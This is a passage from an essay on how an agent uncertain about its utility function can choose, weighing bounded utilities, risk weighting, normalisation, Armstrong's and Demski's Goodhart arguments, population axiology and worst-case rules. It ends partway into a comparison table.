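A limit on penalties has a similar effect. If the agent caps each disaster penalty at 1,000, outcome C scores −39.0 with the uncertain steepness, close to its original −34.7. But the penalty with k = 1 reaches the cap at −6.9, so an agent that was sure of k = 1 would penalize −7 and −70 equally, and would accept a near-certainty of −70 for a tiny chance of recovery (own calculation). The designers can raise the cap so that the penalty reaches it at a lower value, but the unlikely steepness then regains its influence.

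Bounding also makes the value of an act depend on things it cannot affect. On Baker's function, five happy lives are worth about 5 points if the world's total is otherwise 0, and about 0.3 if it is otherwise 200 (own calculation). The agent might therefore need to know how many people lived well in the distant past. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) counts this among the general drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism, and gives events in ancient Egypt as an example.

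Baker adds a difficulty peculiar to moral uncertainty. An agent that takes its moral doubts seriously should also doubt whether a bounded function is the right response to them. If it gives some credence to plain expected choiceworthiness, which is unbounded, and again weighs by stakes, the unbounded rule dominates because far more is at stake according to that rule. The agent could refuse to use expected value to choose between the two rules, on the ground that one decision theory is correct whether or not the agent believes it. That position is coherent, but it is in tension with the reasons for hedging between moral theories.

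### Tiny probabilities and attitudes to risk

The agent could ignore hypotheses whose probability falls below some threshold, say one in a million. Which hypotheses it ignores then depends on how finely it divides them. A credence of 0.01 that k is about 3 is well above the threshold, but if the agent spreads that credence evenly over 20,000 slightly different values of k, each has a probability of one in two million and the agent ignores them all (own calculation). Baker lists further objections, including that the agent would treat a gamble that almost certainly pays a penny, but has a tiny probability of doom, as simply winning a penny.

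A less drastic approach is the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*. A risk-averse agent replaces the probability of getting more than the worst outcome with a smaller number, such as its square. A fair coin toss for 10 points or nothing is then worth 2.5 instead of 5. In Baker's example of the fanatical theory, the square of 0.00001 is so small that the agent chooses the moderate option. But if the fanatical theory's stakes rise from a million to more than 50 billion, the agent chooses that theory's option again (own calculation). Large enough stakes will always have this effect unless the weight falls to zero, in which case the problems of ignoring probabilities return.

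Risk aversion makes the problem of catastrophic penalties worse because it gives more weight to the worst case. For example, if an agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst case, a 1 per cent chance of the steep penalty counts as almost 2 per cent (own calculation). Only an agent that was risk-seeking about losses would give the penalty less weight, and people are unlikely to want that attitude towards catastrophe.

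A related suggestion is that the agent exclude hypotheses it *knows* to be false, even if it gives them some credence. This may work against the mugger, since people plausibly know that he has no magical powers. Baker doubts that anyone has comparable knowledge about morality. Every moral theory has an *amplified* version that ranks all options the same way, for the same reasons, but multiplies the stakes by a thousand or a billion. We cannot tell these versions apart using the usual ways of testing moral theories. A disaster penalty with an unknown multiplier raises the same difficulty, because evidence about which outcomes are worse does not show how much worse they are.

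### Taking the stakes out of the comparison

Normalisation rescales each candidate by the spread of its scores, which completely removes the influence of amplification. If the agent rescales the two disaster penalties so that a fall from 0 to −5 produces a loss of one unit under each, the steep penalty accounts for 1 per cent of the expected loss instead of 99 per cent.

Baker objects that normalisation also removes differences in stakes that ought to count. He imagines an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and in Dudeism, a half-serious, film-inspired religion that mainly teaches people to take it easy. Most people would say the agent should spend much more on helping the poor than on bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence. The problem is just as clear for disaster penalties, because an agent that normalises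 can no longer represent the possibility that a catastrophe is far worse than it had thought.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes the dominance of high-stakes theories to how agents assign values to options. Makins proposes that the agent ask how much it would desire an option on the supposition that a theory is true, rather than how much value the theory gives the option. The agent's own desires would then limit the influence of a theory with enormous stakes. This is attractive, but if those desires stop growing at some point, the agent in effect has a bounded utility function, and if they keep pace with the stakes, the high-stakes theory still dominates.

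### Why every remedy has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. A *timid* theory permits an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

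A chain of trades illustrates the problem. Suppose an agent has a guaranteed gain and can trade it for a 99 per cent chance of a gain ten times as large. Most people would accept. Now suppose the agent keeps trading, each time multiplying the gain by 10 and the probability by 0.99. After a thousand trades the probability is about one in 23,000 (own calculation), and it keeps falling towards zero with further trades. If every trade is an improvement and improvements add up, the agent must prefer the last gamble to the original guaranteed gain. To avoid this, the agent must either refuse a trade that looks just as good as the one before or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

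An agent could also accept fanaticism. Baker thinks that research into high-stakes moral theories would then become a top priority and would soon lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism, in search of ever larger infinities. The agent would have to follow whichever theory dominated. He takes this as a reason to prefer rules for moral uncertainty that do not maximise an expected value. For a mixture of disaster penalties, the least disruptive remedy is probably a cap that takes effect only when the variable is well below any level the agent expects it to reach, because this leaves ordinary trade-offs almost unchanged. But the designers would have to choose the cap with very little evidence, the same difficulty Weitzman found with his floor.

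## Diminishing returns and growing stakes

A cap on a penalty is an extreme case of diminishing returns, since losses beyond the cap add nothing to it. Milder curvature is also important because it determines whether an agent with a mixture of utility functions divides its resources among the things that might matter or puts them all into one.

### All or nothing

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One candidate utility function gives it a point for every turn in the left square, and the other gives it a point for every turn in the right square. The robot has credence 0.501 in the first and 0.499 in the second. A turn on the left is therefore worth 0.501 expected points and a turn on the right 0.499, so the robot goes left and stays there forever.

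Armstrong argues that the policy is better according to both functions *ex ante*, before anyone knows which will get the higher credence. This answers the objection that such a small difference should not make the second function irrelevant. A person who cares only about the right square, and thinks either function is equally likely to get the higher credence, can expect half a point per turn if the robot follows the likelier function. If the robot keeps walking back and forth, it spends half its turns in the middle, and she gets only a quarter of a point per turn (own calculation). She would object to the robot's choice only after learning that her function had the lower credence.

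This defence is weaker than it looks, because a robot that stayed a thousand turns on each side before crossing would lose almost nothing during the crossings, and each function would average nearly half a point per turn. Sharing therefore loses very little when the functions are linear, but it also brings no benefit, because an even chance of getting everything is worth exactly as much as getting half for certain. An agent that wants to share anyway needs a different rule, such as a bargaining rule applied to the candidate functions.

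The defence also assumes that the true function is as likely as its rival to get the higher credence. Armstrong thinks this assumption is often false. Human values are complicated, and a method for learning them may favour simple hypotheses, so the true function would tend to get the lower credence. He considers this the hardest problem to fix.

A related problem arises when the true function is hard to satisfy. Suppose a turn of work earns 1 point on a simple candidate but only half a point on a complicated one. The robot will then work on the complicated candidate only if its credence in that candidate is above 2/3 (own calculation). With many candidates, the robot works on those that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated the prize. Normalisation removes this problem,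 but every method introduces some distortion of its own.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah commented that the robot has no way to learn which function is right. If it could find out, it would earn a full point per turn instead of 0.501, so it should be willing to spend a long time investigating before settling anywhere.

### Twenty units and two variables

The same thing happens when an agent divides a budget. Suppose it has 20 units to split between x and y. Variable x certainly matters. Variable y matters with probability q, and if it does, each unit of it counts double. With linear value, the mixture is

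x + 2q·y.

A unit of x is worth 1 and a unit of y is worth 2q, however much of each the agent already has. The agent therefore puts all 20 units into x when q is below 1/2 and into y when q is above 1/2.

Now suppose that both variables have diminishing returns, so that the mixture is

√x + 2q·√y.

The agent moves units from x to y until the last unit adds the same value to each, which happens when y/x = (2q)². If q is 0.25, the ratio is 1/4, so x gets 16 units and y gets 4. The table shows how much y receives at other credences, and also covers value that grows with the logarithm of the amount (own calculation).

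| Probability that y matters | Linear value | Square-root value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.51 | 20 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 13.8 | 12 |

Changing q from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the whole budget when value is linear, but less than half a unit with the other two functions. An agent with diminishing returns therefore does not need to know its credences very precisely.

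The split also limits how badly things can go. In the square-root case with q at 0.25, if y turns out not to matter, the agent scores 4, about 11 per cent less than the 4.47 it could have had. If y does matter, the agent scores 8 out of a possible 10, compared with only 4.47 if it had put everything into x (own calculation).

The agent hedges more when returns diminish faster. If value grows as the 0.9th power of the amount, which is close to linear, the agent gives y only 0.02 units at q = 0.25 (own calculation). An agent with slightly curved values can therefore behave almost exactly like one with linear values.

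Armstrong gives the robot a mild curve of this kind. After n turns in a square, the next turn there earns

1/(log n + 1)

points instead of 1. He also makes later turns count for slightly less than earlier ones, since otherwise no policy would be best: the robot would want to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right. With this discount, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares without end, whatever the exact discount rate and however unequal the credences, as long as neither is zero.

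The robot eventually acts on the less likely utility function, but the wait can be very long, perhaps longer than the lifetime of the universe. If crossing were free, a robot with credences of 0.501 and 0.499 would leave the left square after two turns. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1 it would stay for about 3,000 turns, and with 0.99 and 0.01 for about 4 × 10⁴² (own calculation).

Armstrong thinks diminishing returns explain part of why people fear Goodhart effects. People know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both, but the examples they reason about often use linear functions, which imply that it would be just as good. If human values were linear and the other problems were solved, people would have no reason to fear the robot's choice.

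### Compromises and conflicts

An agent can also give something to both candidates when one option is fairly good for each. Armstrong adds two squares to the robot's world. The first gives 0.7 points on the left-hand function and 0.5 on the right-hand one, and the second gives the reverse. With credences of 0.501 and 0.499, the first new square is worth

0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 ≈ 0.600,

which beats the 0.501 available in the left square. The robot settles there, although each function's value is linear in time. It would go back to the left square only if its credence in the left-hand function rose above 0.625 (own calculation).

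Conflict has the opposite effect. Suppose one square gives 1.5 points on the left-hand function and −0.1 on the right-hand one, and another square gives the reverse. The robot chooses the first square, which has an expected value of about 0.70 points (own calculation), even though this loses 0.1 points on the right-hand function, the less likely one. Someone who did not know which function would be more likely would still accept this, because she would expect 0.7 points per turn.

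If the *Pareto boundary*, the set of all Pareto optimal policies, is rounded, a middle policy scores well on every utility function, and small errors in the credences do little harm. If it is flat, a small error can lead the agent to choose a policy at one end. Armstrong expects flat boundaries to be more common when functions directly oppose each other than when they only compete for resources. An example of direct opposition is negative utilitarianism, which values only the reduction of suffering, paired with a function that rewards happy lives.

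### A true function with credence below one half

Abram Demski (2019) argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a mixture of utility functions may give the true one no consideration unless the agent's credence in it is above one half. A credence sets the rate at which the agent trades one function against another, so it does not guarantee any function a share of the resources.

The one half comes from comparing two options when every candidate utility function runs from 0 to 1 and the agent gives the true one credence q. An option that scores 1 on all the other candidates and 0 on the true one has an expected score of 1 − q, and an option with the opposite scores has an expected score of q. The agent therefore prefers the first option if q is below 1/2. If q is above 1/2 and some option scores 1 on the true function, the agent's choice must score at least 2 − 1/q on that function. This minimum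 is 1/3 at a credence of 0.6 and 8/9 at 0.9 (own calculation).

Demski acknowledges that this is a worst case. Candidate functions get high credences because they fit human intuitions or predict human behaviour, so they probably agree with the true function about many things. An option that is perfect according to all the other candidates is therefore unlikely to be worthless according to the true function. But he doubts that anyone can rule out such an option without assumptions about what highly optimised options look like.

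He illustrates the worry with an AI that has credence 0.5 in a function that counts paperclips and 0.5 in one that counts staples. The AI could make an object that serves as both, but if that object needs much more material than a plain paperclip, it will make only paperclips or only staples and gamble on having guessed right. This happens only if the combined object needs over twice as much material, because one that needs less yields more expected points from the same material (own calculation). The example therefore requires a fairly severe conflict between the two aims.

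In reply, Armstrong said that the argument works only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable would greatly reduce value, maximizing the mixture will preserve that variable even at a low credence. He suggested that human values are close to a smoothed minimum of several features, so the value of an outcome depends mostly on whichever feature is doing worst.

The reply is correct if the loss is steep enough, but using a minimum does not guarantee that. Suppose that either only x matters, or the value of an outcome is the smaller of x and y. The second function makes an outcome without y worthless, but an agent whose credence q in it is below 1/2 still gives y nothing, because moving one unit from x to y gains one point on that function and loses one on the first. If each of the first few units of y added k points instead, the agent would provide them once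 k was above (1 − q)/q, which is 3 at a credence of 0.25 and 9 at a credence of 0.1 (own calculation). A key variable with a low credence is therefore safe only if losing it lowers utility several times as much, on the common scale, as protecting it does.

Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed but was reluctant to make it about resources. He preferred to start from the fact that the candidates are generalisations from the same data, which makes it hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing others. He was not sure this was enough. Armstrong thought they both agreed that such information reduces Goodhart effects, and that it was unclear whether it could remove them completely.

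### What happens when resources grow

If one variable has diminishing returns and the other does not, the split depends on how much there is to divide. Suppose that x certainly matters and is worth √x, while y has only a 0.05 chance of mattering but is worth one point per unit if it does. The mixture is √x + 0.05·y. The first 100 units go to x, because each adds more than 0.05 points, and every later unit goes to y. With the same credences, an agent with 20 units gives y nothing, while an agent with 10,000 units gives y 99 per cent of them (own calculation).

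*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) finds this pattern in population axiology, the theory of how to rank outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. On the Total View, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, and on the Average View it is the average. The person-affecting views discussed in the paper count only the people who already exist, or only those who will exist whatever the agent does. Greaves and Ord show that as populations grow, an agent that maximises expected value ends up choosing as if the Total View were true, even if its credence in that view is very low.

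This can happen in two ways. First, the stakes on the rival views can shrink. Suppose N people have an average well-being of 50, and the agent can add one person with a well-being of 10. On the Total View, this adds 10 points, whatever N is. On the Average View, it lowers the average by 40/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. If the agent has credence 0.01 in the Total View and 0.99 in the Average View, and treats one point of average well-being as equal to a million points of total well-being, it should add the person once N is above about 400 million (own calculation). With a different exchange rate, there would still be a threshold, but at a different N.

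Greaves and Ord point out that this reverses the common intuition that an extra life of below-average quality improves a small population but makes a large one worse.

In other cases, the stakes on the Total View grow while those on its rivals stay bounded. Suppose an action would make the present generation slightly better off but raise the risk of human extinction. The benefit has a fixed size on a person-affecting view, but the loss on the Total View increases without limit with the number of future people who might never live. Similarly, settling other planets involves a fixed loss to the present generation and a gain that increases with the number of settlers.

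The paper considers whether real populations are large enough for this to matter. It assumes that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people per century who each live a hundred years, or 10,000 future generations. The present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime well-being to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. On the Total View, this gains the equivalent of 0.1 generations and loses 0.001, for a net gain of 0.099. On the person-affecting view, the only effect is the loss of 0.001. The net gain on the first view is 99 times the loss on the second, so a credence of slightly more than 1 per cent in the Total View is enough to favour the sacrifice.

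Greaves and Ord assume that space settlement covers 100,000 planets, each inhabited for 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If launching the settlements lowers one generation's well-being by 10 per cent, the ratio of gain to loss is 100 million to 1.

The extinction figure is sensitive to how long humanity is expected to survive. If that were only another 10,000 years, the gain on the Total View would equal the loss from the sacrifice, and the agent would have no reason to make it (own calculation). The settlement figure leaves much more room for error.

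Greaves and Ord also make a technical correction involving *critical-level* views, on which an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above some level α. The Total View is the case in which α is zero. Several such views together act like a single view whose level is the credence-weighted average of their levels. For example, a credence of 0.4 in the Total View and 0.1 in a view with level α has the same effect as a credence of 0.5 in a view with level α/5. If the extra people would have mediocre lives, this combined view could make the agent oppose a larger population just as strongly.

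To avoid being outweighed by the Total View, a theory would need a preference for the risky action that grew without limit as the number of threatened future people grew. A "Reverse Total View", on which more well-being makes the world worse, would meet this condition, but nobody finds that view plausible. Greaves and Ord know of no serious candidate that meets it except some critical-level views.

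This could be a reason to reject expected value for moral uncertainty, because the agent ends up following a theory it thinks is probably false. Greaves and Ord think that reaction is reasonable, and they accept it in some cases. For example, a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire should not affect how anyone behaves. But they argue that the Total View is different, since it has serious defenders and every rival has implausible consequences too, so a careful agent should probably give it at least 1 per cent. Acting on a 1 per cent credence is more like insuring a house than like fanaticism. This is a fair answer for the extinction case but less convincing for settlement, where by the same arithmetic a credence of one in a million would be enough to determine the agent's choice.

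### Growth and the common scale

The growing influence of the Total View depends on a scale that stays fixed as the population grows. In their estimates, Greaves and Ord assume that a unit of well-being for someone alive today is worth the same on both views. They found that if the agent normalises the views instead, the Total View dominates only under some methods and in more complicated circumstances.

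Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, show how much the scale can matter when some views have an upper limit on value. They compare the best future humanity could feasibly reach with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion free and happy people live in or near the solar system. On an unbounded view, the common-sense utopia is worth perhaps 0.0001 as much as the best feasible future, because it uses so little of the available universe. On two bounded views, it is worth 0.8 as much.

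If extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1 on every view, an agent with equal credence in the three views values the common-sense utopia at about 0.53 (own calculation). The agent should therefore prefer that utopia to a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this scale depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, someone comparing options of a known size would then have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth. That seems absurd, since the discovery gave no evidence against the view. Normalising by variance and looking for cases on which pairs of views agree both avoid such a drastic result. Both methods give the unbounded view more influence over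 futures better than extinction, though Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which scale is right.

Even a bounded function can be nearly linear over the range that an agent can affect. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if value is bounded for the universe as a whole, and the universe contains many other civilisations, then everything humanity does changes the total only slightly. In the earlier budget example, suppose that 10,000 units of x and 10,000 of y already exist elsewhere, and that the square roots apply to the totals. With q at 0.25, the agent now gives all 20 of its units to x instead of splitting them 16 to 4 (own calculation).

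To keep its reason to hedge, the agent would have to apply the curve only to the difference its own actions make. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. For example, these views can recommend an option that is less likely than another to reach any given level of overall goodness.

### Value as a product

Diminishing returns make an additional unit of a variable more valuable when there is little of it. If value is a product of several factors, losing any one can also make the others worthless. This is a graded version of what happens with necessary variables.

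In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future could have almost everything humans care about and still be pointless because one thing was missing. If nobody minded repetition, for example, people might spend eternity reliving a single perfect experience. If consciousness were missing, there would be achievements but nobody to enjoy them. He thought that more than one value could be essential in this way, but not that all of them were.

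In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises several doubts about the claim that small differences in values ruin the future. He knows of no airtight argument for it. The best available argument is that two similar utility functions agree about ordinary outcomes but may disagree about the extreme outcomes that a powerful optimiser finds, and this does not show when or why they would disagree. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples remove an entire value, which is a very particular way of being slightly wrong. And the argument may prove too much. Some people would be content with perfect experiences in a simulated world, and if the claim is true, their ideal future is worthless to Yudkowsky, and perhaps every person's ideal future is worthless to everyone else. Values might avoid this problem if they *saturate*, so that a moderate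 amount of resources satisfies them, but then an AI's values might saturate too.

Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, use a simple model of this idea in which the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected product is 1/2ᴺ. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile (own calculation).

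A future can therefore do well on almost every factor and still be poor overall. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected edition of these essays, gives the example of six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Raising the third factor to 0.5 would raise the product to 0.35 (own calculation).

The evidence for the model is mostly by analogy. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that personal wealth has roughly the distribution expected from a product of many factors, and that someone whose life goes well except for severe depression may be much worse off than someone without depression. The depression example is more relevant, since wealth is only a means to other things. But many functions other than a product would also imply that severe depression can make an otherwise good life much worse.

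The numbers also depend heavily on the five factors being independent. If they always rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high (own calculation). Some correlation seems likely, because a society that reasons well about one moral question will probably reason well about others.

A product also needs a meaningful zero for every factor. Suppose one future scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two factors, and another scores 0.45 on both. The products are 0.16 and 0.20, so the second future is better. If we add 1 to every score, the products become 2.16 and 2.10, and the first is better (own calculation). If we added the scores instead of multiplying them, this change would not affect the order. Anyone who proposes a product therefore has to define what a complete absence of freedom or diversity would be, which is harder than saying that one place has more of it than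 another.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding from the model that a near-best future is very unlikely. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for those arrangements. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could also still be far better than the world today, as a contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out.

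Averaging softens the loss of a factor when the agent is unsure which factors belong in the product, just as it does with necessary variables. Suppose each of the six factors above has an independent 0.5 chance of mattering. A factor that doesn't matter is replaced by 1, so a factor with value f multiplies the total by 0.5 + 0.5f on average. The factor at 0.03 then cuts the total by about half instead of by 97 per cent, and the future scores 0.43 instead of 0.021 (own calculation).

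The agent may therefore neglect a factor that is in fact essential. Suppose it divides its resources between x and y, each measured as a fraction of the total, and value is either x alone or x times y. If its credence that value is the product is 0.5 or less, it gives y nothing. It gives y a third of its resources at a credence of 0.75, and half if it is certain. These figures also depend on how the functions are scaled. If the agent first gives both functions the same range, it starts giving resources to y once its credence exceeds 0.2 (own calculation).

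## Worst-case and other cautious rules

A mixture allows a likely gain to make up for a possible ruin, and it can neglect a variable that turns out to be essential. An agent that finds this too dangerous can follow a *worst-case rule* and rank options by the lowest score that any candidate utility function gives them. If U_σ is the utility function for one selection σ of relevant variables, the agent maximises

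μ(x) = min over σ of U_σ(x).

The agent's credences then decide only which candidates are on the list.

In the earlier comparison, outcome A scored 19 under every candidate, while outcome B, which lost one possibly necessary variable, scored 39 under most of them and −1 under the rest. The minimum is 19 for A and −1 for B, so the agent chooses A, whereas the mixture favoured B. Raising the linear variables further would not change this choice, because some candidates would still give B a score of −1.

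When the outcome is uncertain, it matters whether the agent takes the minimum before or after averaging over outcomes. Suppose a fair coin decides between an outcome that scores 1 on one candidate utility function and 0 on another, and an outcome with the reverse scores. The gamble is worth 0 if the agent takes each outcome's minimum score and then averages, but 0.5 if it calculates expected utility under each candidate and then takes the minimum (own calculation). Armstrong takes the minimum for each outcome first, so that μ is itself a utility function.

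### Linear, disaster and necessary variables

Armstrong compared the minimum with the mixture for each kind of variable. If n₁ of the linear candidates matter, the worst case is that they are the n₁ with the lowest values, so an agent that maximizes the minimum considers only those. Suppose two of four linear variables matter. Values of 10, 10, 10 and 10 give a minimum total of 20, and values of 9, 9, 50 and 50 give 18. The agent chooses the first outcome, although the mixture scores the two outcomes 20 and 59 (own calculation). Armstrong thinks the mixture is right here, because people can by definition trade linear variables against each other. If low values were especially bad, the designers should also have listed the variables as necessary or disastrous.

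For a single disaster variable, the two rules are similar. The mixture multiplies the penalty by n₃/N₃ and the minimum leaves it at full size, but this factor makes little difference to an exponential penalty. The rules differ more when several variables are far below zero. If one of two disaster candidates matters, and they stand at −5 and −4.9, the minimum counts only the one at −5, so it gives no value to bringing the other back to zero. The mixture values that improvement at about 67 points (own calculation).

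The mixture and the minimum differ most when a candidate necessary variable is lost. The mixture reduces the linear value by the fraction n₂/N₂, while the minimum removes all of it, as if every candidate were certain to be necessary. In Armstrong's extreme example, only one of 10²⁴ candidates is necessary. Under the mixture, losing one candidate barely reduces the value, but an agent using the minimum would give up any amount of linear value to prevent that loss.

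The agent behaves even more strangely after a loss. In outcome B one necessary candidate is already gone, so the minimum is −1 whatever the linear variables are. The agent would cut all four linear variables from 20 to 0.01 for a one-in-a-million chance of restoring the lost variable, because this gives the minimum a tiny chance of rising from −1 to −0.98. The mixture would fall from 25.7 to about −1 (own calculation). The agent would accept the same trade if the linear variables started at 20 million, so there is no limit to how much it might sacrifice.

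### Can a better mixture replace the minimum?

Armstrong concludes that any good reason for using the minimum is also information that designers can use to improve the mixture. If the mixture has a problem, they should ask how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then adjust the mixture accordingly. If a theorem limited how much the minimum could lose, for instance, they could use that theorem to build the mixture. He admits that he has not fully proved this, and that his comparison was unfair to the minimum because he took the minimum of candidates he had designed for averaging. Designers could choose functions better suited to a minimum, but he thinks this would take much the same work as building a good mixture.

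The claim is convincing when someone is cautious because of a belief about value. For example, if she prefers A to B because she thinks the lost variable is probably necessary, she only has to include that credence in the mixture for it to favour A too.

A more general argument also supports Armstrong. If the agent can choose at random between its options and takes the minimum of the candidates' expected scores, the choice with the highest minimum also maximises some weighted sum of the candidates, for the same geometrical reason that Stiennon used for Pareto optimal policies. But the weights depend on the options. Suppose option P scores 10 on candidate u and 0 on v, while option Q scores 0 on u and 2 on v. Choosing P with probability 1/6 gives the highest minimum, and this maximises a weighted sum only if u has weight 1/6 and v has weight 5/6. If Q scored 50 on v instead, the weights would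 have to be 5/6 for u and 1/6 for v (own calculation).

These weights are not credences, because nothing made v less credible between the two cases. An agent with fixed credences can't match the minimum rule's choices in both cases, and it would want to match them only if it distrusted its credences.

Armstrong mentions a practical reason for such distrust. People may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, and a cruder rule might then be safer. Ideally an AI would allow for this when building its mixture, but he accepts that people may not be able to program it to do so.

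### Distrusting the probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, in which people can imagine the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* notes that regulators in this position are tempted to adopt the *maximin rule*, which selects the option whose worst case is least bad.

In a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because the probabilities of red and black add up to 1, so at least one of the two bets on that urn is at least as good as a bet on the first.

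Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule that can explain it. The agent has one utility function u but a set C of probability distributions. It values an option f at

V(f) = min over P in C of the expected value of u(f) under P.

Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. A bet that pays 100 points is then worth 40 on either colour, compared with 50 for the first urn.

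Two axioms distinguish the rule from ordinary expected utility. Standard theory requires that if f is better than g, then a gamble between f and any third option h is better than the same gamble between g and h. *Certainty-independence* requires this only when h has the same result in every state of the world. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if two options are equally good, a random choice between them is at least as good as either. In the urn example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so it is worth 50 instead of 40. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences fit the formula exactly when they satisfy these two axioms and conditions such as transitivity and continuity.

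Their theorem concerns uncertainty about facts. To apply the rule to uncertainty about value, we can replace states with candidate utility functions, as long as the candidates already share a scale. Let q be the credence that the variable lost in outcome B is necessary. Then B's expected score is 39 − 40q. If the agent can say only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.4, B's lowest expected score is 23, and the agent chooses B. If q could be as high as 0.6, the lowest is 15, and the agent chooses A. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the result is the plain minimum, −1 (own calculation). So the rule lets an agent be as cautious as its ignorance warrants, provided it can specify the range.

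### What the rule does not protect against

*Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against maxmin expected utility, uses two boxes to illustrate a weakness of the rule. In Box 1, drawer A holds a gamble that loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 and otherwise wins $99,300, for an average gain of $3. Drawer B holds a sure $2. In Box 2, drawer A holds a similar gamble with an average gain of $5, and drawer B holds a sure $10. The player must choose a drawer without knowing which box she has, and she cannot assign probabilities to the boxes. The lowest average gain is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so she should choose A under the rule, and she then loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100.

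The rule is cautious about the boxes but allows ordinary gambles inside them. Similarly, an agent that considers the worst case over utility functions can be as willing as ever to gamble on facts. The essay's alternative is to express caution in the utilities. If losing $1,000 would hurt more than the winnings would help, the utilities should reflect this, and drawer A is then no longer appealing under either rule.

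Another example in the essay is a tennis match that is already over. The agent knows that its credence that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. If C contains both, the agent will refuse a bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one. The same problem arises with necessary variables, since each candidate either is necessary or is not. The essay still accepts the rule as a rough guide for people, because they are overconfident and most goods have diminishing returns for them.

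In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski gives a more general reason for distrusting credences. Maximising a mixture is clearly best if the true utility function was drawn from the agent's distribution, or if the distribution expresses the agent's exact uncertainty. He doubts that anyone could program a distribution that meets either condition, and thinks it would be good enough at best. An average of slightly wrong utility functions is usually slightly wrong too, so he sees no reason why maximising it without limit should be safe.

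He would at least want the agent's estimates to be *calibrated*, so that nobody could improve them by systematically raising or lowering them. Updating credences on evidence does not guarantee this. An agent may keep making high estimates even after seeing them repeatedly turn out too high. Calibration would correct such errors in familiar cases, but it would help less with extreme outcomes, which the agent has rarely seen.

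This is a good reason not to rely on one exact set of credences, but a weaker reason to use the minimum. The minimum also depends on which candidate functions are listed, and its guarantee is worth little if the true function is not among them.

### Rules between the average and the minimum

The *smooth minimum* gives extra weight to low scores without ignoring the others. If candidate i has credence pᵢ and gives an option the score Uᵢ, its formula is

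S = −(1/k) × ln(p₁e^(−kU₁) + … + pₙe^(−kUₙ)).

S is close to the mixture when k is near zero and close to the minimum when k is very large. The agent prefers B to A as long as k is below about 0.035 (own calculation).

When outcomes are certain, ranking them by S is the same as ranking them by the average of −e^(−kUᵢ). So the smooth minimum is a mixture in which each candidate has diminishing returns, which is good support for Armstrong's claim. In his comments on Demski's essay, Armstrong likened human values to a smooth minimum of several features. He added that if nobody knows which features these are, the best approximation is a smooth minimum of all the features, with different weights.

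Another rule averages over the worst fraction of the hypotheses. The agent sorts the candidates from lowest to highest score and averages over only the first part of the list, up to a total credence of α:

W = (1/α) × (credence-weighted sum of the scores in the worst α).

Financial analysts call this *conditional value at risk*. When α = 1, the rule is the mixture, and as α approaches zero, it becomes the minimum. When α = 1/2, outcome B scores (−1 × 1/3 + 39 × 1/6) ÷ 1/2 ≈ 12.3. The agent prefers B only if α is above 2/3. The rule is a case of maxmin expected utility in which C contains every distribution that gives no candidate more than 1/α times its original credence (own calculation).

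| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 19 | 25.7 | B |
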